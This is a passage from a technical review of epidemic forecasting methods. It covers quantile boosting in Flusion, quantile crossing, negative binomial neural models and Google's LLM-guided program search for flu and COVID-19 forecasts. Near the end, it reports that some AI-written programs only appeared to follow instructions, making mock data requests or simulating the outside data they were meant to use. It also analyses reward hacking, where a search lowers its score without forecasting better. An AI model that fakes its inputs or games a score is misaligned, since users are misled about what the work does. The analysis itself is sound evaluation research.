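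Taking the median over the resamples reduces the influence of any one season on the forecast. The resulting interval is about as wide as a typical fit's, so it does not widen when the fits disagree. Like a plug-in forecast, it leaves out uncertainty about the fitted values.

### What the fourth root changes

Quantiles remain correct when converted back to counts because every step of this procedure preserves order, as taking logarithms does. The same isn't generally true of means. For counts of 16, 81 and 256, the fourth roots are 2, 3 and 4, with both a mean and a median of 3. Raising 3 to the fourth power gives 81, the correct median, but the mean of the counts is about 118. The forecaster has to replace any negative predicted fourth root with zero, because raising a negative number to the fourth power would give a positive count.

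The transformation also changes how much each error matters in training. Near a rate of x per 100,000, an error of one admission per 100,000 becomes about x^(−3/4)/4, so it counts eight times as much at a rate of 1 as at a rate of 16. A 10% error counts twice as much at 16 as at 1. It would count 16 times as much on the natural scale and equally on the log scale. Step 3 then removes most of the remaining difference between large and small states.

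With unlimited data for every combination of inputs, these weights would make no difference, because the same quantile minimizes the expected loss on any increasing scale. In practice, a tree puts quiet and busy weeks in the same group. On the natural scale, the 0.9 quantile of their changes would depend mostly on the busy weeks and be far too high for the quiet ones. The fourth root makes the changes equally variable if the variance of admissions grows as the mean to the power 1.5. This power is halfway between 1, for the Poisson, and 2, which a negative binomial with constant k approaches at large counts.

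### The same loss with very different coverage

Flusion's real-time forecasts had a relative WIS of 0.61 over all states and horizons, compared with 0.73 for CDC's ensemble. Flusion's 50% intervals contained 58% of outcomes and its 95% intervals contained 97%, so both were slightly too wide, mainly because the lower quantiles were too low. The upper quantiles were fairly well calibrated.

Ray and colleagues then removed parts of the model and reran the season with the data available at each date. In these reruns, Flusion has its final design for the whole season, so its results differ slightly from its real-time results.

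| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting, without corrections to the older signals | 0.600 | 51.0% | 94.0% |
| Flusion (average of three models) | 0.622 | 55.8% | 96.3% |
| Main boosting model | 0.625 | 52.9% | 94.7% |
| Boosting, without the fourth root | 0.642 | 49.7% | 94.8% |
| Boosting, without inputs for the current level | 0.698 | 52.3% | 94.4% |
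| Boosting, trained location by location | 0.780 | 32.7% | 89.1% |
| Bayesian autoregression | 0.815 | 48.5% | 91.7% |
| Boosting, trained on admissions only | 0.857 | 36.1% | 83.8% |
| Baseline | 1.000 | 28.2% | 88.8% |

Every boosting model in the table minimized pinball loss, yet coverage of the 50% intervals ranged from 33% to 53%. Minimizing pinball loss is therefore not enough to produce calibrated forecasts. It places about 90% of the *training* outcomes below the fitted 0.9 quantile, but the same share of new outcomes will fall below it only if the model has learned patterns that recur. With few seasons to learn from, a flexible model can fit the peculiarities of individual epidemics. The fitted 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles then move toward the past outcomes, and the gap between them becomes too small for future ones. This probably happened when the researchers restricted the training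 data, although they did not test for it directly.

Here too, a model scored well despite serious overconfidence. The model trained location by location would have ranked among the top three individual entries on WIS, even though its 50% intervals contained only a third of outcomes.

Some of the researchers' choices had little effect or made the forecasts worse. They had adjusted the FluSurv-NET rates for changes in testing and multiplied outpatient visits for flu-like illness by the share of flu tests that were positive. The model did slightly better without either correction. The fourth-root transform improved the WIS by less than 3% and had almost no effect on 95% coverage. Averaging the three models raised coverage above that of any single model, as expected in theory when the components are close to calibrated and make different errors.

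The autoregression is a useful comparison because it trained only on admissions. It assumes normally distributed errors on the fourth-root scale, so it needs to estimate only a spread for each location rather than 23 separate quantiles. It scored better than the boosting model trained only on admissions, and its 95% intervals contained 91.7% of outcomes, compared with 83.8% for the boosting model. Assuming a shape for the error distribution seems to have helped when data were scarce, but the two models also differ in other ways, including how they use recent weeks and how they forecast several weeks ahead.

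### Beyond one season

These results come from one American flu season. Flusion's weaknesses that winter were typical of flu models. In many northern states, admissions peaked near Christmas and again in late February or early March, and Flusion usually predicted a continued decline when admissions were about to rise to the second peak. It was also trained on final data but made its forecasts from first reports. This mismatch didn't determine its rank, since Flusion still came first when the researchers excluded forecasts whose most recent count was later revised by ten admissions or more. The researchers warn that a model trained on a long record of seasonal flu might do worse in a pandemic.

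The team was still using Flusion two years later. In February 2026, Delphi compared it with other flu models, including a Google entry called FluBoostQR, whose name suggests that it uses the same method. Its inclusion doesn't show that Flusion kept its lead, and the evidence that joint training improves Flusion's calibration still comes only from 2023–24.

### When separately trained quantiles cross

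Because the models are trained separately, their 23 quantiles can come out in the wrong order. Suppose a state has 200 admissions, and flu is rising fast in the week after Christmas. The model for the median may group this week with other weeks of fast growth, in which the median change was +30%, and predict 260. The model for the 0.55 quantile may group it with other weeks after Christmas, in which 55% of changes were −10% or lower, and predict 180. These quantiles have crossed, because a count can't have a 50% chance of being at most 260 and a 55% chance of being at most 180. Real models combine many trees, so the gaps are usually smaller, but neighboring quantiles are so close together that small errors can reverse their order.

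Unlike those of online trackers, the quantile estimates of separately trained models cross because each model has its own estimation error. The true quantiles are always in order, so crossing means at least one fit is wrong. Taking the median over 100 resamples makes crossing rarer but can't rule it out.

Forecasters most often repair crossing by sorting the fitted values. Sorting can't worsen the WIS or increase the total distance between the fitted quantiles and the true ones. For example, if the true quantiles at two levels are 200 and 206 and the fitted ones are 212 and 198, the errors add up to 12 + 8 = 20 before sorting and 2 + 6 = 8 afterward. But sorting only rearranges the values, so if the fitted quantiles are all too close together, the sorted forecast is just as overconfident.

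A joint model can avoid crossing altogether. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (Arık, Li and colleagues, 2020) combined an epidemic model with machine learning and added a layer that produces ordered quantiles. The layer calculates one number per quantile level from inputs that compare the model's recent predictions with the observed counts. It then replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps a running total from the lowest level to the highest. Each quantile is the total at its level, so quantiles can be equal but never cross. For example, outputs of 60, 25, 15, −3 and 40 become 60, 25, 15, 0 and 40, which give quantiles of 60, 85, 100, 100 and 140.

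The layer then adjusts the quantiles so that the median matches the model's point forecast. If that forecast is 120, multiplying the quantiles by 1.2 gives 72, 102, 120, 120 and 168. Arık and colleagues trained all levels together by minimizing a weighted interval loss. They describe the resulting intervals as well calibrated and illustrate this with 14-day forecasts, but a few example curves can't establish coverage. Keeping the quantiles in order doesn't ensure coverage either, because ordered quantiles can still be much too narrow.

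### Why the outer quantiles need more seasons

Only one training outcome in 40 should exceed the 0.975 quantile, so the data contain little information about where it lies. LightGBM's default settings allow groups of as few as 20 examples. In a group that small, the 0.975 and 0.99 quantiles both depend on the one or two highest outcomes.

The standard error of a quantile q estimated directly from n independent outcomes is approximately

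√[τ(1 − τ)/n] / f(q)

where f(q) is the probability density there. The density is low in the tails, so the error is large. For normally distributed outcomes, the table compares this with estimating only a mean and a standard deviation and calculating the quantile from them. Both columns are in units of σ/√n, where σ is the true standard deviation.

| Quantile level | Estimated directly | Calculated from a fitted normal distribution |
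|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.975 | 2.67 | 1.71 |
| 0.99 | 3.73 | 1.93 |

Estimating the 0.975 quantile directly takes about 2.4 times as much data as computing it from a fitted distribution to the same precision, and the 0.99 quantile takes about 3.8 times as much. This advantage depends on the fitted distribution having the right shape.

Because the same epidemic affects many states, the data contain far fewer independent outcomes than rows. If one season in ten has an exceptionally steep rise, one season of data has a 90% chance of including no such rise, and 11 seasons have a 31% chance. Flusion's FluSurv-NET data covered 11 training seasons, which may help explain why its upper quantiles were good. Trees also extrapolate poorly, because they build their forecasts from past outcomes. A rise much steeper than any in the training data is likely to exceed every quantile they predict.

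### A neural network for the mean and the spread

Flexible models don't have to give up the negative binomial. In DeepNB-STAR, the neural model behind the Japanese syphilis forecasts, Huang uses one network to produce both parameters of the distribution. Given the past, the count in prefecture s and week t is negative binomial with

mean = exp f(Xₛₜ), size k = exp g(Xₛₜ)

The inputs X summarize recent counts in the prefecture, its five nearest neighbors and Japan as a whole, and include the time of year. The network also receives 26 weeks of raw counts at each scale and learns a short numerical code for each prefecture. It has three hidden layers of 64 units. Training maximizes the likelihood, and the final model averages three networks with different random starting points.

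To forecast more than one week ahead, Huang simulates 1,000 paths, as forecasters do with the endemic-epidemic model. During development, a version that forecast each horizon directly did worse at every horizon.

The network can represent relationships that a log-linear model with a single coefficient for neighbors cannot. In the syphilis data, increasing the neighbors' counts from zero to 32 a week raises the expected count by 52% in a prefecture with one case a week, but by only 7% in one with 20 cases. As in the German measles data, the fitted k rises with the count, from about 7 in a prefecture with no recent cases to 55 in one with 80 a week. The variance therefore grows more slowly than the square of the mean.

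### What the error bounds guarantee

Huang also proves how fast such a model can learn. The proofs measure the distance between the fitted distribution p and the true distribution p₀ by

H² = 1 − Σ √[p(y) p₀(y)]

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Averaged over the observed prefecture-weeks, H² is at most a sum of three kinds of error. They come from the network's inability to represent the true functions exactly, from imperfect training, and from the network's complexity relative to the amount of data. The proof doesn't require the epidemic to behave the same way from year to year, but it does require the counts to follow a negative binomial distribution given the inputs.

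How quickly the error falls with more data depends on how complicated the true relationship is. If the log-mean is an arbitrary smooth function of 13 inputs, the squared error falls as n^(−4/17), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the function first combines the inputs into four components, each using at most seven inputs, the rate is n^(−4/11). Halving the squared error then takes about 7 times as much data instead of 19 times. For a simpler class of functions, Huang proves that no method can learn substantially faster, but the proof requires some inputs to come from outside the epidemic.

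A further theorem connects these errors to coverage. It bounds how far an interval's true coverage can fall below the probability that the fitted model gives it. For S locations, h weeks ahead and B simulated paths, with φ as the learning rate above, the shortfall is at most on the order of

√(hSφ) × (log n)² + 1/√B

Because the bound grows only with √h, simulating week by week need not make errors grow rapidly. But the bound is far too loose to certify a real interval. With 63,074 prefecture-weeks, 47 prefectures and a horizon of four weeks, its first term is about 225 if we set the unknown constant to 1, while the shortfall can never exceed 1. The theory also restricts the size of the networks' weights, and the networks used for the actual forecasts don't meet that restriction.

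In simulations with 250 weeks of data from a single series, the network estimated the log-mean less accurately than a simple negative binomial regression. With 500 weeks, its squared error was less than half the regression's. The coverage of its 90% intervals for forecasts four weeks ahead was off by an average of 3.7 percentage points with 250 weeks of data and 0.4 with 16,000.

The coverage bound for forecasts several weeks ahead assumes that locations are independent given the past. Without that assumption, the model can still learn the distribution for each location, but the guarantee depends on the number of weeks rather than the number of prefecture-weeks, and it no longer applies to totals across locations. In another simulation, ten sites shared random shocks with a correlation of 0.9. The 95% intervals contained 97% of individual counts but only 49% of totals. For Japan's national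 counts, widening the intervals according to earlier errors raised coverage from 81–92% to 92–96% but made them 1.2 to 1.5 times as wide.

### Results for four diseases

Huang compared DeepNB-STAR with other models on 677 weeks of forecasts from 2012 to 2024, made one to four weeks ahead. The diseases were syphilis, severe *E. coli* infection, legionellosis (a lung infection) and amebiasis (an intestinal infection). The Temporal Fusion Transformer is a neural network that produces quantiles directly and is trained with pinball loss on log-transformed counts. DeepAR is a neural network that has a negative binomial output and doesn't use data from neighboring prefectures. The regression model is also negative binomial, and the log of its mean is linear in its inputs. Each cell gives the weighted interval score (WIS) over nine quantile levels, then the coverage of the 95% intervals.

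| Model | Syphilis | *E. coli* | Legionellosis | Amebiasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNB-STAR | 0.503, 98% | 0.594, 98% | 0.286, 98% | 0.148, 99% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.507, 98% | 0.600, 98% | 0.288, 98% | 0.149, 99% |
| Negative binomial regression | 0.529, 98% | 0.603, 98% | 0.288, 98% | 0.149, 99% |
| DeepAR | 0.557, 95% | 0.624, 96% | 0.315, 96% | 0.161, 98% |
| Last count carried forward | 0.690, 95% | 0.889, 96% | 0.398, 96% | 0.213, 98% |

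DeepNB-STAR had the lowest WIS for all four diseases, but its lead over the transformer was only 0.6% to 1.0%. The difference was statistically significant only for amebiasis, which was also the fairest test because Huang fixed the final model before fitting anything to the amebiasis data. For legionellosis, averaging six transformers instead of three nearly eliminated the gap, and for *E. coli* the transformer was clearly better from 2012 to 2015.

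The simple regression was within 1% of DeepNB-STAR on the two rarest diseases and about 5% worse on syphilis, where cases had risen steeply. A more flexible mean seems to help most when counts are large enough to show complicated patterns. Flexibility can also hurt performance. In a simulation on 47 sites, an earlier version of the network, with constant k, was 3.4% better than the regression when the true relationship was nonlinear but 2.8% worse when it was log-linear.

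Much of the excess when 95% intervals contain 98% or 99% of outcomes arises because these counts are small whole numbers, not because the forecasts are underconfident. One week ahead, DeepNB-STAR's 95% intervals held an average of 98.3% to 99.1% of the probability in its own forecasts, and they contained 98.1% to 99.0% of outcomes. These figures agree closely, although for legionellosis coverage was 0.6 percentage points below the forecast probability. The transformer's quantiles don't contain enough information for the same check.

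These were retrospective forecasts of final counts, so they don't show how accurate the models would be when reports arrive late. Huang also wrote compact versions of the transformer and DeepAR and used default settings, while DeepNB-STAR had gone through several rounds of improvement on syphilis.

### Learned quantiles and negative binomial intervals compared

Learned quantiles can form a distribution of any shape, which helps when forecast errors don't fit a standard one. Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10 in nine weeks out of ten and 30 in the rest, and the forecaster can't tell which weeks are which. A normal distribution with the correct overall variance gives 50% intervals that contain 60% of outcomes, 95% intervals that contain 95%, and 98% intervals that contain 97%. No single width makes all three correct, and a negative binomial with one size parameter,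 k, has the same limitation. Separate quantile models could make all three correct, given enough data. However, they give no probabilities beyond the 0.99 quantile, while the negative binomial assigns a probability to every count. Its probabilities for extreme counts are only as reliable as the assumed tail, because most of the data used to estimate k come from ordinary weeks.

The negative binomial has a clearer advantage for small counts. If the probability of no admissions is 60%, 14 of the hub's 23 quantiles are zero, and 14 separate models each have to learn to predict zero. They may instead predict 0.3 or 0.7 admissions, which the forecaster must round. A count distribution assigns a probability to zero directly. For syphilis one week ahead, DeepNB-STAR gave zero cases an average probability of 45.6%, and 45.1% of prefecture-weeks had no cases.

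A negative binomial model that simulates whole paths can also forecast totals and peak weeks. Separate quantiles for each week aren't enough to do this. Suppose admissions in each of two weeks are independent and normal, with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Each week's 0.9 quantile is about 126, but the total has a 96.5% chance of falling below the sum of those quantiles, so the sum isn't the total's 0.9 quantile. Forecasting the total also requires knowing how the weeks are related, which Flusion's output doesn't include. DeepNB-STAR produces a joint forecast, but its poor coverage of national totals shows that such a forecast can still get the relationships wrong.

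The negative binomial needs less data than separate quantile models, which gives it an advantage when records are short and its shape is roughly right. Flusion made up for short records by training on data from other places and signals, so it doesn't show that quantile models work well with little data, and its ablations suggest that they don't.

Neither Flusion nor DeepNB-STAR isolates the effect of the distribution from the rest of the model. Flusion's boosting models and autoregression differ in much more than their outputs. DeepNB-STAR was trained on likelihood and the transformer on pinball loss, but they also differ in architecture, inputs and method of forecasting several weeks ahead, which can easily account for a gap of 1%. DeepAR also has a negative binomial output, yet its WIS was between 5% and 11% higher than DeepNB-STAR's. On syphilis, the first version of DeepNB-STAR was 1.7%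 behind the transformer and the final version was 0.8% ahead, although both had a negative binomial output. A clean test would train the same network on the same data twice, once with a negative binomial output and once with ordered quantiles, and compare coverage as well as WIS.

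## Forecasting programs written by AI to minimise the score, 2025 to 2026

Ray and colleagues tested Flusion's design by removing one part at a time and rerunning the season's forecasts. If a language model writes the variants, a computer can run thousands of such tests. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that does this. Its six scientific test problems included forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions for the 2024–25 season.

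### How the search works

ERA starts from a prompt that describes the task, the data and the score. It then repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes a Python program that turns past admissions into quantile forecasts.
2. The system runs the program on past weeks and computes its average WIS.
3. It stores the program and its score in a tree, attached to the earlier program it was adapted from.
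4. It picks a stored program and asks the language model to improve it, supplying the code and its score.

In step 4, the system picks the program with the highest priority:

priority = rank score + √N / [n × (1 + V)]

Better programs have a higher rank score. The tree holds n programs, V counts the visits to this program and its descendants, and N is the total over all programs. The second term favors programs that the search has rarely tried to improve, so the search can return to an old idea when the current one stops leading to improvements.

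In each COVID-19 search, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 2,000 programs, each of which took about a minute to run. ERA chose a program by its average WIS over six weekly reference dates, used it for the dates that followed, and then searched again. Six dates, four horizons and 52 jurisdictions give 1,248 forecasts to score, covering only nine weeks of one epidemic.

### What the programs were

The resulting ERA forecasts, which Aygün and colleagues call Google Retrospective, had an average WIS of 25.9 for the season, 11% better than the hub ensemble's 29.1.

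In a separate experiment, the researchers gave ERA short descriptions of eight models from the COVID-19 hub and had it write its own versions. Six scored better than the originals. The other two lacked outside data that the original teams had used. ERA also wrote hybrids of each pair of models, and it wrote programs based on ideas from two other Google AI tools. Of about 50 programs in all, 14 beat the hub ensemble over three reference dates in April 2025, and 10 of those were hybrids.

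Most of the programs recombined familiar methods. Many used LightGBM to predict quantiles, as Flusion does, with inputs from an epidemic model or past seasons. The best hybrid combined a model that projects admissions from the estimated reproduction number with one that uses the quantiles of past admissions at the same time of year. It scored 11.63 over the three April dates, compared with 12.85 for the hub ensemble. It had ranked second on the previous six dates, so hindsight probably doesn't explain all of its success. Three weeks are too few to rank models, however. Google Retrospective beat the ensemble over the whole season but scored 14.39 on the same three dates, 12% worse than the ensemble.

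A few programs only appeared to follow their instructions. One was supposed to use wastewater data but made mock requests to a data source instead. Another simulated the outside data it needed. Human reviewers noted these substitutions, which a search guided by WIS alone cannot detect.

Aygün and colleagues write that the programs' intervals were much narrower than the ensemble's but still consistently contained the outcome. They illustrate this with four jurisdictions on three dates, far too few cases to distinguish 95% coverage from 80%.

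### Revised data

ERA's forecasts for the whole season used admissions counts as they stood on May 1, 2025. The teams behind the hub ensemble had only the counts published by each week's deadline, many of which later changed. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, argue that this leakage, in which a test gives a model information it could not have had at the time, explains virtually all of ERA's advantage.

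The invented forecast used throughout shows how much one revision can matter. Suppose a state first reports 100 admissions for last week, late reports raise the count to 140, and 140 people are also admitted in the week being forecast. Two forecasters each take last week's count as the median and put the same relative intervals around it, but one has the original count of 100 and the other has the revised count of 140.

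| | Using the first report | Using the revised count |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 140 |
| 50% interval | 85 to 118 | 119 to 165 |
| 95% interval | 60 to 170 | 84 to 238 |
| WIS when 140 occur | 21.2 | 6.2 |

The second forecaster's score is 71% better, although neither knows more about how the epidemic will develop. The 50% interval contains the outcome only when the forecast uses the revised count, so leakage can make forecasts look better calibrated as well as more accurate.

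Leakage can also make a program's future intervals too narrow. Suppose forecasts from final counts have typical errors of 20%, and first reports differ from final counts by an independent error of typically 15%. Real-time errors are then √(20² + 15²) = 25%, and 95% intervals learned from final counts would contain only 88% of outcomes in real use.

To test for leakage, Bracher and Funk grouped the season's 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the last available count later changed. In this table, relative WIS compares Google Retrospective with the hub ensemble, not with the baseline.

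| Later change in the last count | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

Google Retrospective and the ensemble were equally good where the last count was barely revised, but Google Retrospective was 31% better where revisions changed the count by more than a quarter. The nine largest revisions, measured in admissions, make up 0.6% of the state-weeks but account for 20% of the total difference in WIS. In those nine cases, the average WIS was 88 for Google Retrospective and 189 for the ensemble. Holiday reporting is especially prone to revision, and a single reference date, December 28, 2024, accounts for 28% of the total difference, some of which may come from the same nine cases. On that date, the average WIS was 49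 for Google Retrospective and 73 for the ensemble.

The table alone doesn't quite prove that leakage explains the whole gain. Without the group that had the largest revisions, Google Retrospective was still 7% better, and a change of 1% to 5% in one count seems too small to improve a forecast by 8%. However, the table groups results only by the change in the last count, and earlier counts may have changed more. Grouping by the change in number of admissions, instead of the percentage change, supports the leakage explanation more strongly. The gain was only 2% in the 61% of state-weeks where the last count changed by ten admissions or fewer, though these are mostly places with small counts. Bracher and Funk rescored the existing forecasts. The decisive test would be to rerun the search with the counts available each week.

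ERA may also have chosen programs using future information. In the published setup, the first search chose a program by its scores on reference dates up to November 9, 2024, and tested it on dates from November 16. But a forecast with a reference date of November 9 extends to November 30. If the search scored all four horizons, as the setup lists, a quarter of the scores it used depended on counts that were not yet available when the November 16 forecasts were due. Even the tie in the table's first row may therefore overstate ERA's performance.

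Aygün and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that they ignored differences in the data available at the time, but attribute the better scores to predictive accuracy "rather than statistical artifacts". They supplied their forecasts for the re-analysis. Bracher and Funk say they will link to any reply from Aygün and colleagues, but their manuscript contains no such link.

*SpatialEpiBench* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) notes that evaluations of epidemic forecasts often just train on earlier dates and test on later ones, which does not reproduce real-time conditions. Real-time forecasters can reduce the harm from incomplete counts by first estimating the complete counts (nowcasting). The German hub that Schienle describes added this step to its forecasting models, though reporting over the Christmas break biased some nowcasts upward in early January.

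### The real-time test of 2025–26

A forecaster who submits before the outcome is known can't use later revisions to the data. Google began sending weekly forecasts to FluSight in November 2025, and soon afterward to the COVID-19 hub and to a new CDC hub for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants and older people. CDC (2026) included Google's model, Google_SAI-FluEns, in the flu forecasts it published in January, so the model's predictions were on record before the outcomes were known.

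In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report that an ensemble of programs written by the system consistently matched or beat the hub ensembles for all three diseases. CDC's evaluation confirms the result for flu. It ranked Google's model first and CDC's own ensemble seventh, according to Shamsi (2026) in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*.

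There is less outside evidence for the other two diseases. In April, Google Research (2026) reported that its forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, counting only the period since it had joined each hub. Nicholas Reich, who runs those leaderboards, consults on the project and co-wrote its paper. RSV had no public leaderboard at the time, only Google's internal analysis. Bracher and Funk, who have no stake in the system, accept that it performed best for all three diseases.

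They see no conflict with their own finding about 2024–25, because models' relative performance varies from season to season and Google had substantially changed its method. In the earlier study, ERA chose one program for each period. The new version combines several, so a program that scored well by luck is less likely to spoil the forecast. The real-time result is therefore good evidence for the new system, although it covers only one winter. It doesn't show that the old system had the 11% advantage claimed for it.

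The WIS penalizes overconfidence so lightly that finishing first does not show that Google's 95% intervals have the right coverage. A hospital that wants to use those intervals needs to know how often they contained the outcome, particularly during the late-December rise.

### Reward hacking under a proper score

In retrospective experiments, Martinson and colleagues also found that minimizing a log-scale score during the search prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its measured score without doing the intended task better.

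The WIS is proper on both scales, so forecasters who know what they believe minimise their expected penalty by reporting it. This guarantee does not extend to a program search, which has no beliefs to report. The search compares the average penalties that imperfect programs received on a limited set of past weeks, and the program with the lowest average may not forecast best.

On the natural scale, a program can improve its average score while getting worse in most jurisdictions. Suppose ten large states have an average WIS of 100 and the other 42 jurisdictions average 5. The overall average is (10 × 100 + 42 × 5) / 52 = 23.3. A new version improves the large states' scores by 10%, to 90, and worsens the others by 40%, to 7. The average falls to 23.0, so the search keeps the change. If every jurisdiction instead starts with a log-scale score of 0.20 and the percentage changes are the same,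 the average rises from 0.20 to 0.26 and the search rejects the change.

The natural scale also leaves less independent evidence to learn from. If a few large states make up most of the score, a program can gain a lot by fitting the quirks of those states in the weeks being scored. With a log-scale score, it has to forecast reasonably well in dozens of places. This is probably a large part of why the log scale helped.

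The log scale can create other loopholes. In the 2024–25 study, Aygün and colleagues replaced missing counts with zeros so that the programs would run. If a state with about 100 admissions fails to report and the evaluator treats the missing count as zero, an accurate forecast has an error of about 100 on the natural scale. On the log scale its error is about ln(101) = 4.6, nearly seven times the error for missing a doubling. A search would reward programs for predicting which states fail to report. Excluding missing outcomes from the score prevents this on either scale.

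Martinson and colleagues added an automated judge to the search to check that the code implements the requested scientific theory, because changing the score can't show whether it does. The judge could catch a program that invents its wastewater data, but it would not catch one that follows the theory and produces intervals that are too narrow.

The leaderboards that Google Research cites rank models by WIS on log-transformed counts. If Google's real-time system was also trained to minimize a log-scale score, its lead might be smaller on untransformed counts, which matter more to hospitals.

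### Selection on a few weeks

Even without a loophole, choosing the program with the lowest score out of many favors lucky ones. Suppose 20 programs are equally good, with a long-run average WIS of 30, and chance moves each one's six-week average by about 2 in either direction. The lowest-scoring program will average about 26.3 over those six weeks and about 30 afterward. With 2,000 such programs, the lowest average would be about 23. Programs in one search are variations on each other, so 2,000 of them behave like a much smaller number of independent programs, but the search still favors lucky programs over slightly better ones.

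This luck did not directly improve Google Retrospective's score of 25.9, because that score comes from later dates than most of those used for selection. It may have exaggerated the gain in another of the paper's comparisons, on a flu forecasting task, where a tree search with Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a WIS of 72.7 and the best of many separate attempts by the same model reached 92.4. Both scores were computed on the validation data that the search used to minimize WIS, so they don't show how much of the gain would carry over to new weeks.

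*Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026) describes a system that searched for better epidemic equations for US data on influenza-like illness from 2010 to 2025, fitting each candidate's parameters before scoring it. When the fitting stopped too early, the scores were unreliable and the search overfitted to them. Under more rigorous scoring, the search found nothing better than the baseline model.

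Selecting a program on a few weeks of data is especially risky for its intervals. Suppose the selection period is six quiet weeks with no turning point, and forecast errors are half their usual size. A program whose intervals are half the right long-run width then has a CRPS 14% lower than a program with the right width. The search therefore picks the narrow one, even though the score is proper and no loophole is involved. When the epidemic turns and errors reach twice their usual size, the chosen program's 95% intervals contain only 38% of outcomes, compared with 67% for the rejected program.

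Developers can reduce this risk by scoring programs on several past seasons, including their peaks, and by combining good programs instead of keeping only the best one. They can also check coverage on seasons that the search never used, separately for rising and falling weeks.

### Dated snapshots and advance registration

Bracher and Funk recommend reconstructing the data exactly as forecasters saw them each week for tests on past seasons. Public archives store dated copies of some surveillance data, and researchers have begun to build tools that fetch these copies and keep them unchanged for scoring. The search that selects programs should also use data as they were available each week, because a search on revised counts will favor programs that rely too heavily on the latest count, even if the final test uses first reports.

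Information about outcomes can still leak when dated snapshots are used. If a language model was trained after a season ended, its training data may include reports of that season, and it could write code that suits a late peak or a double wave. Developers may also rerun a search several times and publish the version with the best test score. Submitting forecasts before the outcomes exist prevents both problems, which is why Bracher and Funk prefer to test new methods in the hubs in real time.

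Testing programs on registered forecasts is slow, because a flu season provides only one new epidemic a year, while ERA can write and score 2,000 programs in a couple of days of computing. Registration also has to cover the submitted quantiles, as it does in the hubs, and not just a team's final rank, so that anyone can work out how often Google's intervals contained the outcome in each phase of the season.
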